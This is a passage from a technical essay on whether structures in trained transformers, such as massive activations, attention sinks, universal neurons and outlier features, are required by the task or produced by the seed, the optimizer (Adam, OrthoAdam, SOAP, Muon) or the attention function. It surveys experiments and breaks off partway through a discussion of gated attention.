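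### A massive activation in a different channel each time

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (October 2026), McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos compared massive activations across three seeds of Pythia-410m and two seeds of their own 51-million-parameter model. In Pythia, the three largest channels at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 with the default seed; 110, 345 and 27 with another; and 424, 584 and 216 with a third. In the smaller model, the largest was channel 207 in one run and channel 263 in the other. The number of sink channels (one to three), the layer where they first appeared and the position of the sink token also varied across seeds.

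The channels should be expected to differ. Neither the random starting weights nor Adam favours any channel, so before training, channel 357 is no more likely to emerge than any of the other 1,023. Two random sets of three channels out of 1,024 would share a channel less than 1% of the time.

The top-ranked channels settle early in training. In Pythia-410m, the three channels that finished on top had held the top three ranks since about step 4,000 of 143,000. In one run of the smaller model, the top channel changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, which stayed on top from about step 5,000.

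This study can't establish whether every seed produces a massive activation. The usual threshold of 100 doesn't suit small models, so McClendon and colleagues counted the largest value at the layer where it stands out most. Every network has a largest value, so by this definition none can lack a massive activation. They also measured how far the leading channels stand apart, by ranking all channels by size and taking the largest ratio between neighbours. In Pythia-410m this ratio grew from about 1 early in training to about 17 at the end. In their own models, which trained for much less time, it stayed low. Even if all three Pythia runs had clearly separated channels, the upper bound on the share of seeds without them would be 63%.

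McClendon and colleagues call the massive activation "a stochastic role, not a fixed dimension", and one of their ablations supports this. At step 16,000 in Pythia-410m, deleting any one of the surviving channels lowered the attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while deleting the top three together lowered it by 0.08, so the channels are partly redundant. They also write that a sink will re-form in other channels if someone suppresses the current ones, "as the seed experiments confirm". The seed experiments don't confirm this, because they only show where large values appear in a new network. They don't test what happens when a network cannot use a particular channel, and McClendon and colleagues list that question as untested.

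### Deciding whether two structures match

Anyone who checked only channel 357 in the other two Pythia runs would have concluded that the structure had disappeared. A seed study therefore needs a rule for matching parts of one network to parts of another, and the choice of rule can determine whether the study finds the structure.

Suppose x and y are uncorrelated quantities with equal variance. One network stores x in channel 1 and y in channel 2, and a second network stores them the other way round. Comparing the networks channel by channel gives a correlation of 0, but they match perfectly if the second network's channels are swapped. A third network stores (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Its channels have correlations of at most 0.71 with the first network's in either order, but a rotation makes the two sets of channels identical.

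A reasonable rule is to allow any rearrangement that leaves a network's function unchanged. Attention heads in the same layer can usually be reordered, so a claim about heads should not depend on their order. The same is true of *neurons*, the units inside a feed-forward block that each apply the nonlinear function to one number. Hidden states also allow rotations, but these can remove a massive activation, so researchers should either allow only permutations when matching massive activations or compare the length of the token's vector.

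A looser rule finds more matches, including accidental ones. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) corrected for this in an early large comparison, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They recorded the activity of every neuron in five GPT-2s, trained with different seeds, over 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlation will be high by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other models. They called a neuron universal if its correlations with its real matches were, on average, more than 0.5 higher than those with its mixed matches.

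Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Many of the universal neurons responded to something clear, such as a particular letter or a comma just before the current token. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold. A neuron whose function is split between two neurons in another model could also fail the test, even though both models perform that function.

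The five GPT-2 medium models were much more alike in the kinds of neurons found at each depth than in their individual neurons. In all five, neurons that make a related group of tokens more likely became more common from about halfway through the layers, and neurons that make such a group less likely outnumbered them near the end. A claim about this pattern would hold for all five models, but a claim that every seed produces a particular neuron would usually fail.

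A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, and more than 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint examined. Deleting them from the trained models raised the loss significantly.

#### When the measuring tool has its own seed

Many researchers now compare *features* instead of neurons. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature. The autoencoder also starts from random weights, so two dictionaries can differ even when they are learned from the same language model.

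The size of the dictionary affects how much autoencoders trained with different seeds differ. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), two autoencoders with different seeds matched on 91.8% of their features when each had 512 features, but on only 54.5% when each had 32,768. If a researcher compared two language models using dictionaries of the larger size and found no match for half of the features, the language models might not differ at all.

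Massive activations make this worse for the features that seem most important. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for five models in which a few directions account for most of the variation in the hidden states. Between 47% and 63% of all features recurred when the autoencoder's seed changed, but only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important ones did. One would expect important features to recur more often, and the paper attributes the reversal to massive activations. The remedy is to first retrain the autoencoder on one unchanged language model and use the resulting mismatch rate as the baseline for comparing two models.

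### One algorithm or two

The choice of description has also changed conclusions about whole algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Many of these networks represent the numbers as points around a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

The *Clock* algorithm adds angles. On a clock face with 12 hours instead of 59, ten o'clock is at 300° and three o'clock is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, or 30° after a full turn, which is one o'clock. Adding the angles requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points. The *Pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint between the points instead. The pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 5 and 8 all add up to 1 on a clock face, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the line. This method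 works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the clock face, because 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. A Pizza network's confidence therefore depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

Zhong and colleagues used that dependence to tell the algorithms apart. They defined a score between 0 and 1 that is low when the network's confidence depends mostly on the distance between the numbers. A network with fixed, uniform attention scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. In their main comparison, every network had perfect accuracy on held-out sums, so neither algorithm was required in a class that includes both kinds of attention. The result is less informative about seeds because, although they mention initialization as a cause, they also varied attention strength and network width, and the split between the algorithms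 largely followed those two.

Two papers from 2025 argue that the networks share one algorithm. Part of the apparent variety comes from *frequency*, the number of times a neuron's activity rises and falls as an input runs from 0 to 58. Different networks settle on different frequencies, so their neurons look unrelated. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) removes this difference by renumbering the inputs. A neuron with frequency 17 goes through 17 waves if one reads the inputs in order, but only one if one reads them in steps of 7, wrapping around from 58 to 0. This works because 17 × 7 is 119, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. After renumbering, neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention look alike. In each network, a neuron responds to a set of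 answers close together on its own circle, and combining several frequencies narrows these sets to one answer.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then compared groups of neurons with the same frequency instead of single neurons. They analysed 703 trained networks with one hidden layer, and 100 seeds of each architecture at each of three depths. In the first layer, the groups in Clock and Pizza networks nearly always formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They found the disc even in a Clock network they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues.

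Since the two sides examined some of the same networks, they disagree mainly about what should count as a different algorithm. The difference in how confidence depends on distance remains, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do not regard it as a difference of algorithm. They also had to widen their own description. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, form a *torus*, the surface of a ring, instead of a disc. They count this as the same family because flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc. This wider description fits every architecture they tried, but it is less specific about how any one network does the sum.

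### Same score, different behaviour

Networks trained from different seeds can also look the same on a test set and behave differently elsewhere. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On the ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

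McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs designed to catch models that take a shortcut, assuming that one sentence implies another if it contains all of the other's words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", even though both use the same words. On pairs like this, the 100 models scored from 0% to 66.2%. The ordinary test therefore did not require whatever a model needs to tell subject from object in these sentences.

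Later work found that the difference also appears in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a 2022 result by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the models by whether their weights lie in the same low-loss region. The groups nearly matched the split between models that used the shortcut and models that used syntax. Saphra described this kind of clustering in her essay.

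These runs give much better evidence of variety than of agreement. All 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT, so a structure found in all of them might come from that pretraining run. The 3% bound for 100 agreements applies only to fine-tuned copies of this BERT.

*PolyPythias* avoids this limit because each run starts from scratch. At each model size, accuracy rose along similar paths for most seeds, but the models often gave different answers to individual questions. A typical pair of seeds scored about 0.5 from roughly step 10,000 to the end of training, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

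### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists have run a similar experiment since 1988, when Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. The populations live in identical flasks with a little glucose and about twelve times as much citrate, which the ancestor could not use as food under these conditions. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to use citrate. If the experiment had ended at 31,000 generations, none of the populations would have been able to use it. One success in twelve is compatible with an underlying rate from 0.2% to 38%.

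The twelve populations began with identical genes and diverged through random mutations, so they resemble training runs that share their starting weights but not their data order. Lenski's group also froze samples along the way, which serve as checkpoints. In 2008, Zachary Blount and colleagues reported restarting evolution from samples of the population that had evolved to use citrate. Citrate use seldom evolved again. It did so more often in bacteria from later samples, and never in bacteria from before generation 20,000.

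A later experiment suggests that the other eleven populations could have benefited slightly from the trait they lack. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential*, inserted the key change into the original ancestor and measured a benefit of about 1%, close to the smallest effect they could detect. They concluded that early citrate users would have lost out to bacteria with more useful mutations. In 11 of 23 strains from the population's later history, the same change was harmful. A useful, attainable trait can therefore be missing from most runs because other changes spread first.

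Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, acknowledge that no other population has evolved citrate use since, but they dispute that the trait depended on a rare history. Their group had obtained citrate users much faster by selecting for them directly. In the terms used here, they changed the recipe, and the rate in Lenski's flasks poorly predicted the rate under the new one.

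To test whether the choice of sink channels in Pythia-410m is settled by step 4,000, researchers can copy Blount's restarts by resuming training from a saved checkpoint with a new data order. If it is settled by then, restarts from later checkpoints should nearly always keep the same three channels, while restarts from the first few hundred steps should often end with different ones.

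## Changing the optimizer

A new optimizer does not change the architecture, so a network that performs equally well without the structure is a counterexample within the same class. Changing the optimizer also tests the suspicion that Adam causes outliers. Outliers sit in individual channels even though the loss does not depend on how the hidden state is rotated, and Adam is one of the few parts of the usual training recipe that is sensitive to the choice of axes.

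### Why Adam can favour particular channels

Plain gradient descent multiplies a weight's gradient by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weight. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v), and subtracts η·m/(√v + ε). The constant ε is tiny and mainly prevents division by zero.

Under Adam, a small but consistent gradient can produce a large weight. If a weight's gradient g is the same at every step, m equals g and √v equals the size of g, so Adam moves the weight by about η per step however small the gradient is. Suppose one weight's gradient is always 1 and another's is always 0.001. With a learning rate η of 0.001, gradient descent moves the first weight by 1 in 1,000 steps and the second by 0.001, while Adam moves both by about 1. A third weight, whose gradient alternates between 1 and −1, hardly moves under either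 rule.

The division also makes Adam's path depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Gradient descent moves them along (3, 4), but Adam's first step moves both by the same amount, along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0). Gradient descent takes the same step as before, but Adam now moves along the old direction (3, 4) instead of (1, 1), although the loss has not changed.

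Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, prove that, for gradient descent in general, rotating the loss and the starting weights rotates the whole training path and changes nothing else. So if neither the architecture nor the random starting weights favor any direction of the hidden state, gradient descent can't favor one either. It might still produce a very long hidden state, but that state is equally likely to point in any direction, and in 1,024 dimensions hardly any direction lies close to a single channel.

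Singh tested this dependence on axes in small transformers that learned modular addition. He trained pairs of networks in which one was a copy of the other with each head's queries and keys rotated together, so both initially computed the same function. After one step of Adam, the two networks differed by about 10,000 times as much as a pair that started with only a tiny perturbation between them. By the end of training, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. With SGD, or with a version of Adam that shares one average of squared gradients among all the weights, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the perturbed ones. The dependence therefore comes from scaling each weight separately, not from momentum or adaptive step sizes in general. But Singh did not measure outliers, and a preference for axes need not produce them.

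Kaul and colleagues propose how Adam might produce channels with unusually large values. If the weights that write to a channel have unusually small squared gradients, Adam divides by a small number and takes disproportionately large steps. This makes the weights large, which in turn makes the channel's values large. In a GPT-2 trained with Adam, they found that the channels with outlying weights in the feed-forward blocks did have unusually small squared gradients. However, the large values could also cause the small gradients. Once one channel dominates a token's hidden state, normalization turns its value into roughly the same number whether it was 2,000 or 3,000, so changing that value barely affects the loss and the gradients for the weights that write to the channel shrink.

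Gradient descent does not tend to align outliers with channels, but it does not tend to remove channel-aligned outliers that already exist either. In a forum comment, Diego Caples guessed that such outliers would persist if training began with Adam and later switched to SGD. *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for Muon, a newer optimizer that passes Singh's rotation test. Large outliers remained after Muon was applied to SigLIP2, an image-and-text model already trained with AdamW (Adam with a modified way of shrinking weights). A test of the optimizer therefore has to start from random weights.

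### Moving the axes

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) first raised the suspicion of Adam in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a 200-million-parameter model, they found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels in a typical layer reached values above 6 somewhere in a test batch. They then looked for what distinguished those channels from any other direction.

They first tested LayerNorm, a normalization that subtracts the mean of the channels and gives each channel its own learned scale. Replacing it with a version with a single scale left the loss unchanged and made the tails, if anything, heavier. They also tested rounding error by rotating the finished model, which changed its loss of about 3.02 far less than a new random seed did.

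In their most informative experiment, they retrained the model with fixed random rotations between the hidden state and the blocks. In one version, every block used the same rotation, so the blocks shared one set of axes and the hidden state had another. In the other, each block's inputs and outputs had their own rotations. Both networks reached essentially the same loss as the original, and the kurtosis of their hidden states was almost exactly 3.

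With the shared rotation, however, the heavy tails reappeared inside the blocks, after the rotation, about as strongly as in the original model. This is where one would expect them if Adam is responsible, because Adam works on the weights as stored, and the stored weights used the blocks' axes. With independent rotations, the tails were small everywhere, presumably because the blocks had no common channel to build up together.

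Elhage and colleagues only tentatively named Adam as the most likely remaining cause of the outliers, because they never trained with another optimizer. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, took up the suggestion to isolate Adam's effect by training with SGD. But the network with independent rotations already shows that channel-aligned outliers are not required for this task at this size, since it predicts text as well as the original and has almost none.

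### Adjusting Adam

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested Adam's division more directly by raising ε. For a weight whose gradient is steady at 0.000001, the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ allows a step of 0.99 times the learning rate. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ cuts the step to 0.09 times the learning rate, while a weight with a gradient of 0.01 moves almost as before. If small squared gradients produce outliers, raising ε should reduce the outliers.

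It did, although by very different amounts. The table gives results for a 125-million-parameter OPT model. The first four recipes add changes cumulatively, and the last is the third recipe with AdamW replaced by another optimizer. He et al. average each channel's size over many tokens before calculating kurtosis, so their values are not comparable with those of Kaul et al.

| Recipe | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
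|---|---|---|
| AdamW with dropout | 25.6 | 16.00 |
| Without dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 |
| Also a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.0004 | 61.4 | 15.40 |
| Also ε of 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 | 15.19 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW, with ε of 10⁻⁸ | 5.1 | 14.80 |

In a 7-billion-parameter model, the larger ε reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but slowed learning considerably.

*SOAP*, in the last row, runs AdamW along axes that it calculates from the gradients and updates during training. With ordinary softmax and LayerNorm, it reduced kurtosis twelvefold compared with AdamW at the same learning rate and gave a better perplexity. This is good evidence that outliers are not an unavoidable result of Adam's speed.

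Rotating Adam's axes can slow training, however. Maes and colleagues found that one random rotation of all the weights together slowed Adam's training of GPT-2 by 16% and of a small vision transformer by 96%. Rotations confined to the weights leading into a single unit did no harm, and axes calculated from each layer's gradients sped up GPT-2's training. So Adam benefits from well-chosen axes, but the standard channels are not the best ones.

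In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) kept Adam and varied other settings of a 6-billion-parameter model. They measured how much each network's accuracy dropped after quantization, since outliers make the drop larger. Stronger weight decay reduced the drop, and so did training in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a wider range than the older float16. They concluded that scale alone does not cause outliers, contrary to what earlier work had suggested.

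The two studies disagree about dropout. Ahmadian and colleagues found that more dropout increased the damage from quantization, whereas He and colleagues found that removing dropout nearly doubled kurtosis and increased the damage. The models differ in size and data, and neither study varied dropout across many training recipes. Dropout might well help in some recipes and hurt in others.

### Two changes that work together

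Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam to keep Adam's speed without favouring the channel directions. It draws a random rotation for each weight matrix at the start of training and keeps it fixed. At every step, it rotates the gradient, applies Adam's averages and division to the rotated numbers, and rotates the update back. It still favours certain directions, but they are random and differ between matrices.

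They combined the two optimizers with the two softmax functions, which gives four arms (an *arm* is one version of the recipe, with all its training runs). The networks below all have 60 million parameters and use normalization with a single scale.

| Attention | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Adam | 31.9 | 313.8 | 77.9 |
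| Softmax-1 | Adam | 31.6 | 105.6 | 81.4 |
| Softmax | OrthoAdam | 32.4 | 260.8 | 10.6 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 31.8 | 7.6 | 7.0 |

For tokens after the first, OrthoAdam produces most of the reduction in kurtosis and softmax-1 produces none. For the first token, neither change alone brings kurtosis below 100, but together they bring it down to 7.6. A researcher who tried the changes one at a time, with a threshold of 100, would have seen the structure persist both times and might have concluded that the task requires it.

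This is a case of *overdetermination*, in which several causes are each enough to produce a structure, so removing any one leaves it in place. For example, if a room has two lamps on, it stays lit when someone switches off either one, so testing each lamp separately would suggest that neither contributes to the light.

A Llama-style network with 130 million parameters is an even clearer example. For tokens after the first, its kurtosis was 170.0 at baseline, 181.2 with softmax-1, 169.5 with OrthoAdam and 6.9 with both. Switching to OrthoAdam lowered kurtosis by 0.5 under ordinary softmax and by 174.3 under softmax-1, so the average reduction of 87.4 is not close to the effect in either case.

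Under ordinary softmax, the Adam and OrthoAdam networks in this example agree to within 2% on every measure that Kaul and colleagues report. That is surprisingly close for two different optimizers, and the corresponding GPT-2 networks differ far more, so the experiment is worth rerunning.

A *factorial design* detects such combinations by training every one of them. With two options for each of k parts of the recipe, it needs 2ᵏ arms, while changing one part at a time needs only k + 1. For five parts, that is 32 arms instead of six. Another approach, which requires less training than the factorial design, is to change everything at once and, if the structure disappears, restore the ordinary parts one by one. Removing a part from the standard recipe tests whether the structure depends on that part when all the others are present, while restoring it to the changed recipe tests whether it is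 enough to bring the structure back when the others are absent.

Testing one change at a time is sometimes enough. He et al. also trained OPT with their own block, which has no standard normalization layers. At the higher learning rate, switching from AdamW to SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 with standard normalization (a factor of 12) and from 12.0 to 1.2 with their block (a factor of 10), so SOAP's effect hardly depended on the normalization. Changing only the block also reduced kurtosis substantially, from 61.4 to 12.0, so testing each change separately would have revealed both effects.

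### Why "Adam is the cause" says too much

Kaul and colleagues call optimizers like Adam the primary contributor to outliers, but their ablation supports a narrower claim. They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters for 40,000 steps. In the table below, the first row is the recipe with all their changes, and each other row restores or replaces one part.

| Recipe | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
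|---|---|---|
| Softmax-1, single-scale normalization, OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| With ordinary softmax | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| With LayerNorm | 26.6 | 188.4 |
| With a separate RMSNorm scale for each channel | 26.7 | 380.9 |
| With Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 |

Restoring any one of the four ordinary parts brings kurtosis back above 100. Kaul and colleagues trained three networks with OrthoAdam, each with one of the other ordinary parts restored, and all three have higher kurtosis than the network they trained with Adam. In this comparison, Adam is sufficient for outliers given the other changes, but none of Adam, LayerNorm and ordinary softmax is necessary.

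The LayerNorm row also qualifies an earlier result from Anthropic. Elhage and colleagues "confidently" ruled out LayerNorm because outliers persisted without its separate scales, but their experiment still used Adam. Once Kaul and colleagues had replaced both Adam and ordinary softmax, LayerNorm was enough to restore the outliers. The original test therefore showed only that outliers don't depend on LayerNorm when the rest of the standard recipe is in place.

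The effect of ordinary softmax is harder to explain than that of LayerNorm or the separate RMSNorm scales, which might favour some channels because they treat channels individually. Softmax acts on attention scores, which do not change when the hidden state and the weights rotate together. It could require the first token to have a long hidden state, but not require that length to lie in a particular channel. OrthoAdam should not favour particular channels either. Something else in the recipe must have selected them, and the explanation based on Adam's squared gradients does not identify it.

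Kaul and colleagues trained the SGD networks eight times as long as the others, with a learning rate of 0.2 instead of 0.001. The low kurtosis of the SGD networks seems to be the simplest evidence that Adam causes the outliers, but perhaps the long training removed them.

Their main experiment includes the missing control, a network of the same size, with softmax-1 and the same normalization, that they trained with Adam for 320,000 steps. Its kurtosis was 175.4 at the first token and 144.2 at the others, so long training does not remove outliers under Adam. SGD with momentum reached a perplexity of 25.3, which is better than the 26.6 of the briefly trained Adam network but worse than the 22.7 that Adam reached in the same number of steps as SGD. At a tolerance of 2 points, the SGD network is therefore no longer a counterexample. The OrthoAdam network still is, with a perplexity of 22.8 and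 a kurtosis of about 10 at the first token and 7 elsewhere.

OrthoAdam may make perplexity slightly worse. In the main results, six pairs of networks differ only in the optimizer. Perplexity with OrthoAdam was equal in one pair and 0.1 to 0.5 higher in the other five. This difference isn't visible when the fully changed recipe is compared with the standard one, because the changed recipe also uses softmax-1, which improved perplexity by about as much.

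All the SGD networks also used softmax-1 and single-scale normalization, so we can't tell from them whether SGD would remove outliers under ordinary softmax, where OrthoAdam failed. He et al. avoided the difference in training speed by using a simple image classifier that SGD and Adam train about equally fast. SGD again produced weaker outliers, but that network has no attention, so the question about softmax remains open.

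Another way to handle slow optimizers is to compare networks at the same loss instead of the same step. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, compared the paths that weights follow during training this way, using a 51-million-parameter model and two seeds. With AdamW, one direction accounted for most of the movement, but there was substantial movement in others. With SGD, the path was nearly a straight line even at a matched validation loss. In another experiment, Xu made Adam's average of squared gradients cover only the current step, and the dominant direction weakened. But accuracy on one of the two training tasks fell from above 0.9 to 0.005, so the result is weak evidence about networks that can do the task.

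### Muon at a trillion tokens

Most of these experiments are small. The largest test of how changing the optimizer affects outliers is *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on 1 trillion tokens, using Muon instead of Adam for most of the weights. Muon computes the update for a weight matrix as a whole and makes it equally strong in every direction where the gradient is nonzero, so rotating the gradient rotates the update in the same way.

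Park and colleagues made two other changes. They used normalization with a single scale, and they added a learned matrix after the token embeddings (the initial hidden states). They still trained the embeddings with Adam, and the matrix spreads any large values in them over many channels. With Muon and both of these changes, the *excess kurtosis* (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, compared with about 1,800 for a standard model. Muon alone left large outliers, so here too the optimizer was only part of the explanation.

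The model kept ordinary softmax and still had attention sinks, so sinks don't need channel-aligned outliers. A good language model can also combine ordinary softmax with a kurtosis near 3, although Kaul and colleagues' networks with ordinary softmax all had high kurtosis at the first token. The embeddings may plausibly be what selected the channels in their OrthoAdam networks, since treating embeddings separately mattered here, but nobody has tested that with their recipe.

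Park and colleagues changed the parts of the training recipe that favour particular channels, but none of those changes lets a head give less than its full attention to the context. The sinks in this model are therefore not evidence that the task requires them.

### Searching without gradients

All the optimizers above follow gradients, so the networks they train could share a structure that comes from gradient descent and not from the task. The most direct check is to draw weights at random, keep only the networks that fit the training data, and examine those. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did this with small image classifiers in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. They also tried random searches that keep a change to the weights whenever it lowers the loss.

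Random guessing is feasible only for tiny training sets. If a random network has an even chance of labelling each image correctly, about one network in 1,000 gets ten images right, and about one in a billion gets 30 right. On training sets this small, networks found by guessing classified new images about as well as SGD-trained networks with a similar training loss, so good generalization in this setting doesn't require gradient descent.

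Chiang and colleagues compared accuracy, not internal structure, but their method is unusually well suited to testing whether a task requires a structure. A sample of random networks that fit the data would show how common the structure is among such networks, with no optimizer to bias the sample. The result would still depend on the distribution of the random weights, and no one could apply the method to a language model.

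Evolution is another alternative to SGD. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues studied networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Each network draws one image by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its colour. They converted evolved networks into ordinary layers and used SGD to train new networks with the same architecture to draw the same images, including a skull and a butterfly.

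The two networks produced nearly identical images but were organized differently inside. In the evolved skull network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest of the skull intact. Similar changes to the SGD network distorted the image in ways that didn't correspond to meaningful changes like these. Since both networks draw the skull, the image requires neither kind of organization.

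It is much less clear that SGD caused the difference. SGD had the finished picture as its target from the start, whereas Picbreeder's users had no fixed target and reached the skull through a long series of other images. Evolution began with very small networks and gradually added connections, while SGD started with the full architecture and random weights. People also selected the evolved images at every generation, and their taste for symmetry and recognizable parts may have favoured networks that represent those parts separately. Kumar and colleagues then chose a few of the site's best-known images, which may not be typical.

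Separating these causes would take more experimental arms, such as SGD training that passes through the same series of images. Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley tried one of the other combinations in 2011, when they gave Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm finished images as targets. The algorithm failed to reproduce them, so there was no equally good network whose internals could be compared with the original's.

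## Changing the attention function or the normalization

Networks trained with OrthoAdam or Muon still had attention sinks as long as they kept ordinary softmax. Testing whether softmax itself produces the sinks requires changing the architecture. This widens the class of networks being tested, so a counterexample with a changed architecture doesn't settle whether a transformer with ordinary softmax needs sinks.

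A new attention function usually changes several things at once, such as the number of parameters, the size of each head's output and the gradients. If attention sinks disappear, any of these changes might be responsible. The most informative studies propose a mechanism that produces the sinks, make the change that should disable it, and also train a nearly identical network in which it should still operate.

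### Why doing nothing might take huge values

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, proposed such a mechanism. In a fine-tuned BERT-base, they recorded every value in the feed-forward outputs of two late layers that was more than six standard deviations from the mean. More than 97% of these outliers were at separator tokens, full stops and commas. The attention head linked to the most affected channel gave almost all its attention to the same tokens. These tokens' value vectors were small, so the head added almost nothing to the hidden states. In a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, the outliers and the attention were concentrated on uninformative patches, often in the background.

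An attention head can leave a token almost unchanged by giving nearly all its weight to a full stop with a small value vector. Softmax can bring the weights on the other tokens close to zero, but never exactly to zero. With only two tokens, reducing the weight on one to 1% takes a score gap of 4.6, 0.1% takes 6.9, and 0.01% takes 9.2. The head computes its scores from normalized hidden states, and normalization shrinks large values. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore argue that the preceding feed-forward block must write an extremely large value to the full stop's hidden state, so that enough remains after normalization to produce the gap. Because the unwanted weights never reach zero, the gradient keeps widening the gap, and these outliers should keep growing as training continues.

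If this is the cause, a network that can reach exact zeros with moderate scores should not develop the outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues replaced softmax with *clipped softmax*:

clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1)

Here x is the list of scores, ζ is at least 1 and γ is at most 0. The formula stretches the weights from the range 0 to 1 to the range γ to ζ, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. With γ = −0.025 and ζ = 1, any weight below about 2.4% becomes exactly zero. In the two-token example, a score gap of 3.7 is enough. A clipped weight also passes no gradient back, so training stops widening the gap.

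### Clipping at zero and clipping at one

Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch with two seeds per setting. They measured the largest value and the kurtosis in the outputs of the attention layers. The table gives averages over the two seeds.

| Clipping | Perplexity | Largest value | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary softmax) | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 |
| At one (ζ = 1.03) | 4.49 | 741 | 1,707 |
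| At zero (γ = −0.03) | 4.41 | 20 | 80 |
| At both ends | 4.43 | 22 | 73 |

Clipping at one is a good control for clipping at zero because it uses the same formula, stretches the weights by the same amount and blocks the gradient of the weights it clips, but can't produce a zero. It left the outliers in place, so stretching or clipping in general doesn't explain why they disappeared with clipping at zero.

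The effect also grew with the amount of clipping at zero. The largest value fell from 407 at γ = −0.005 to 198 at −0.01, 39 at −0.015 and 21.5 at −0.025, where the perplexity was 4.39. Each arm had only two seeds, but such an orderly decline would rarely occur by chance.

However, the control doesn't separate two effects of clipping at zero, which produces exact zeros and also lets a head's weights sum to less than one. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each 0.8%, so at γ = −0.025 every weight becomes zero and the head outputs nothing. Softmax-1 also lets the sum fall below one but never produces an exact zero, and it nearly eliminated the dominance of the first token in Kaul and colleagues' networks. The ability to output very little may therefore matter more than the exact zeros.

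The results for the vision transformer were less clear. Clipping at one again did little, leaving the largest value between 377 and 420, compared with 426 for ordinary softmax. Clipping at zero lowered it to 99 with γ = −0.003, but only to 391 with γ = −0.01. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the outliers return when clipping becomes stronger.

Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, repeated the BERT experiment. Clipped softmax lowered the largest value from 3,857 to 79 and improved perplexity from 4.71 to 4.51. But after fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks, BERT models averaged 68.1 with clipped softmax and 81.7 with ordinary softmax. They attribute the lower score to sequence length. Training used sequences of 128 tokens, and in a shorter sequence the average weight is larger, so the same clipping removes less of the total and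 the head's output changes in size. Clipped BERT is a counterexample if the task is filling in masked words in sequences of the training length, but not if the task includes fine-tuning on shorter texts.

### A failure on OPT, and a missing control

Bondarenko and colleagues also tested gated attention, in which a head's output is

sigmoid(G(x)) · softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

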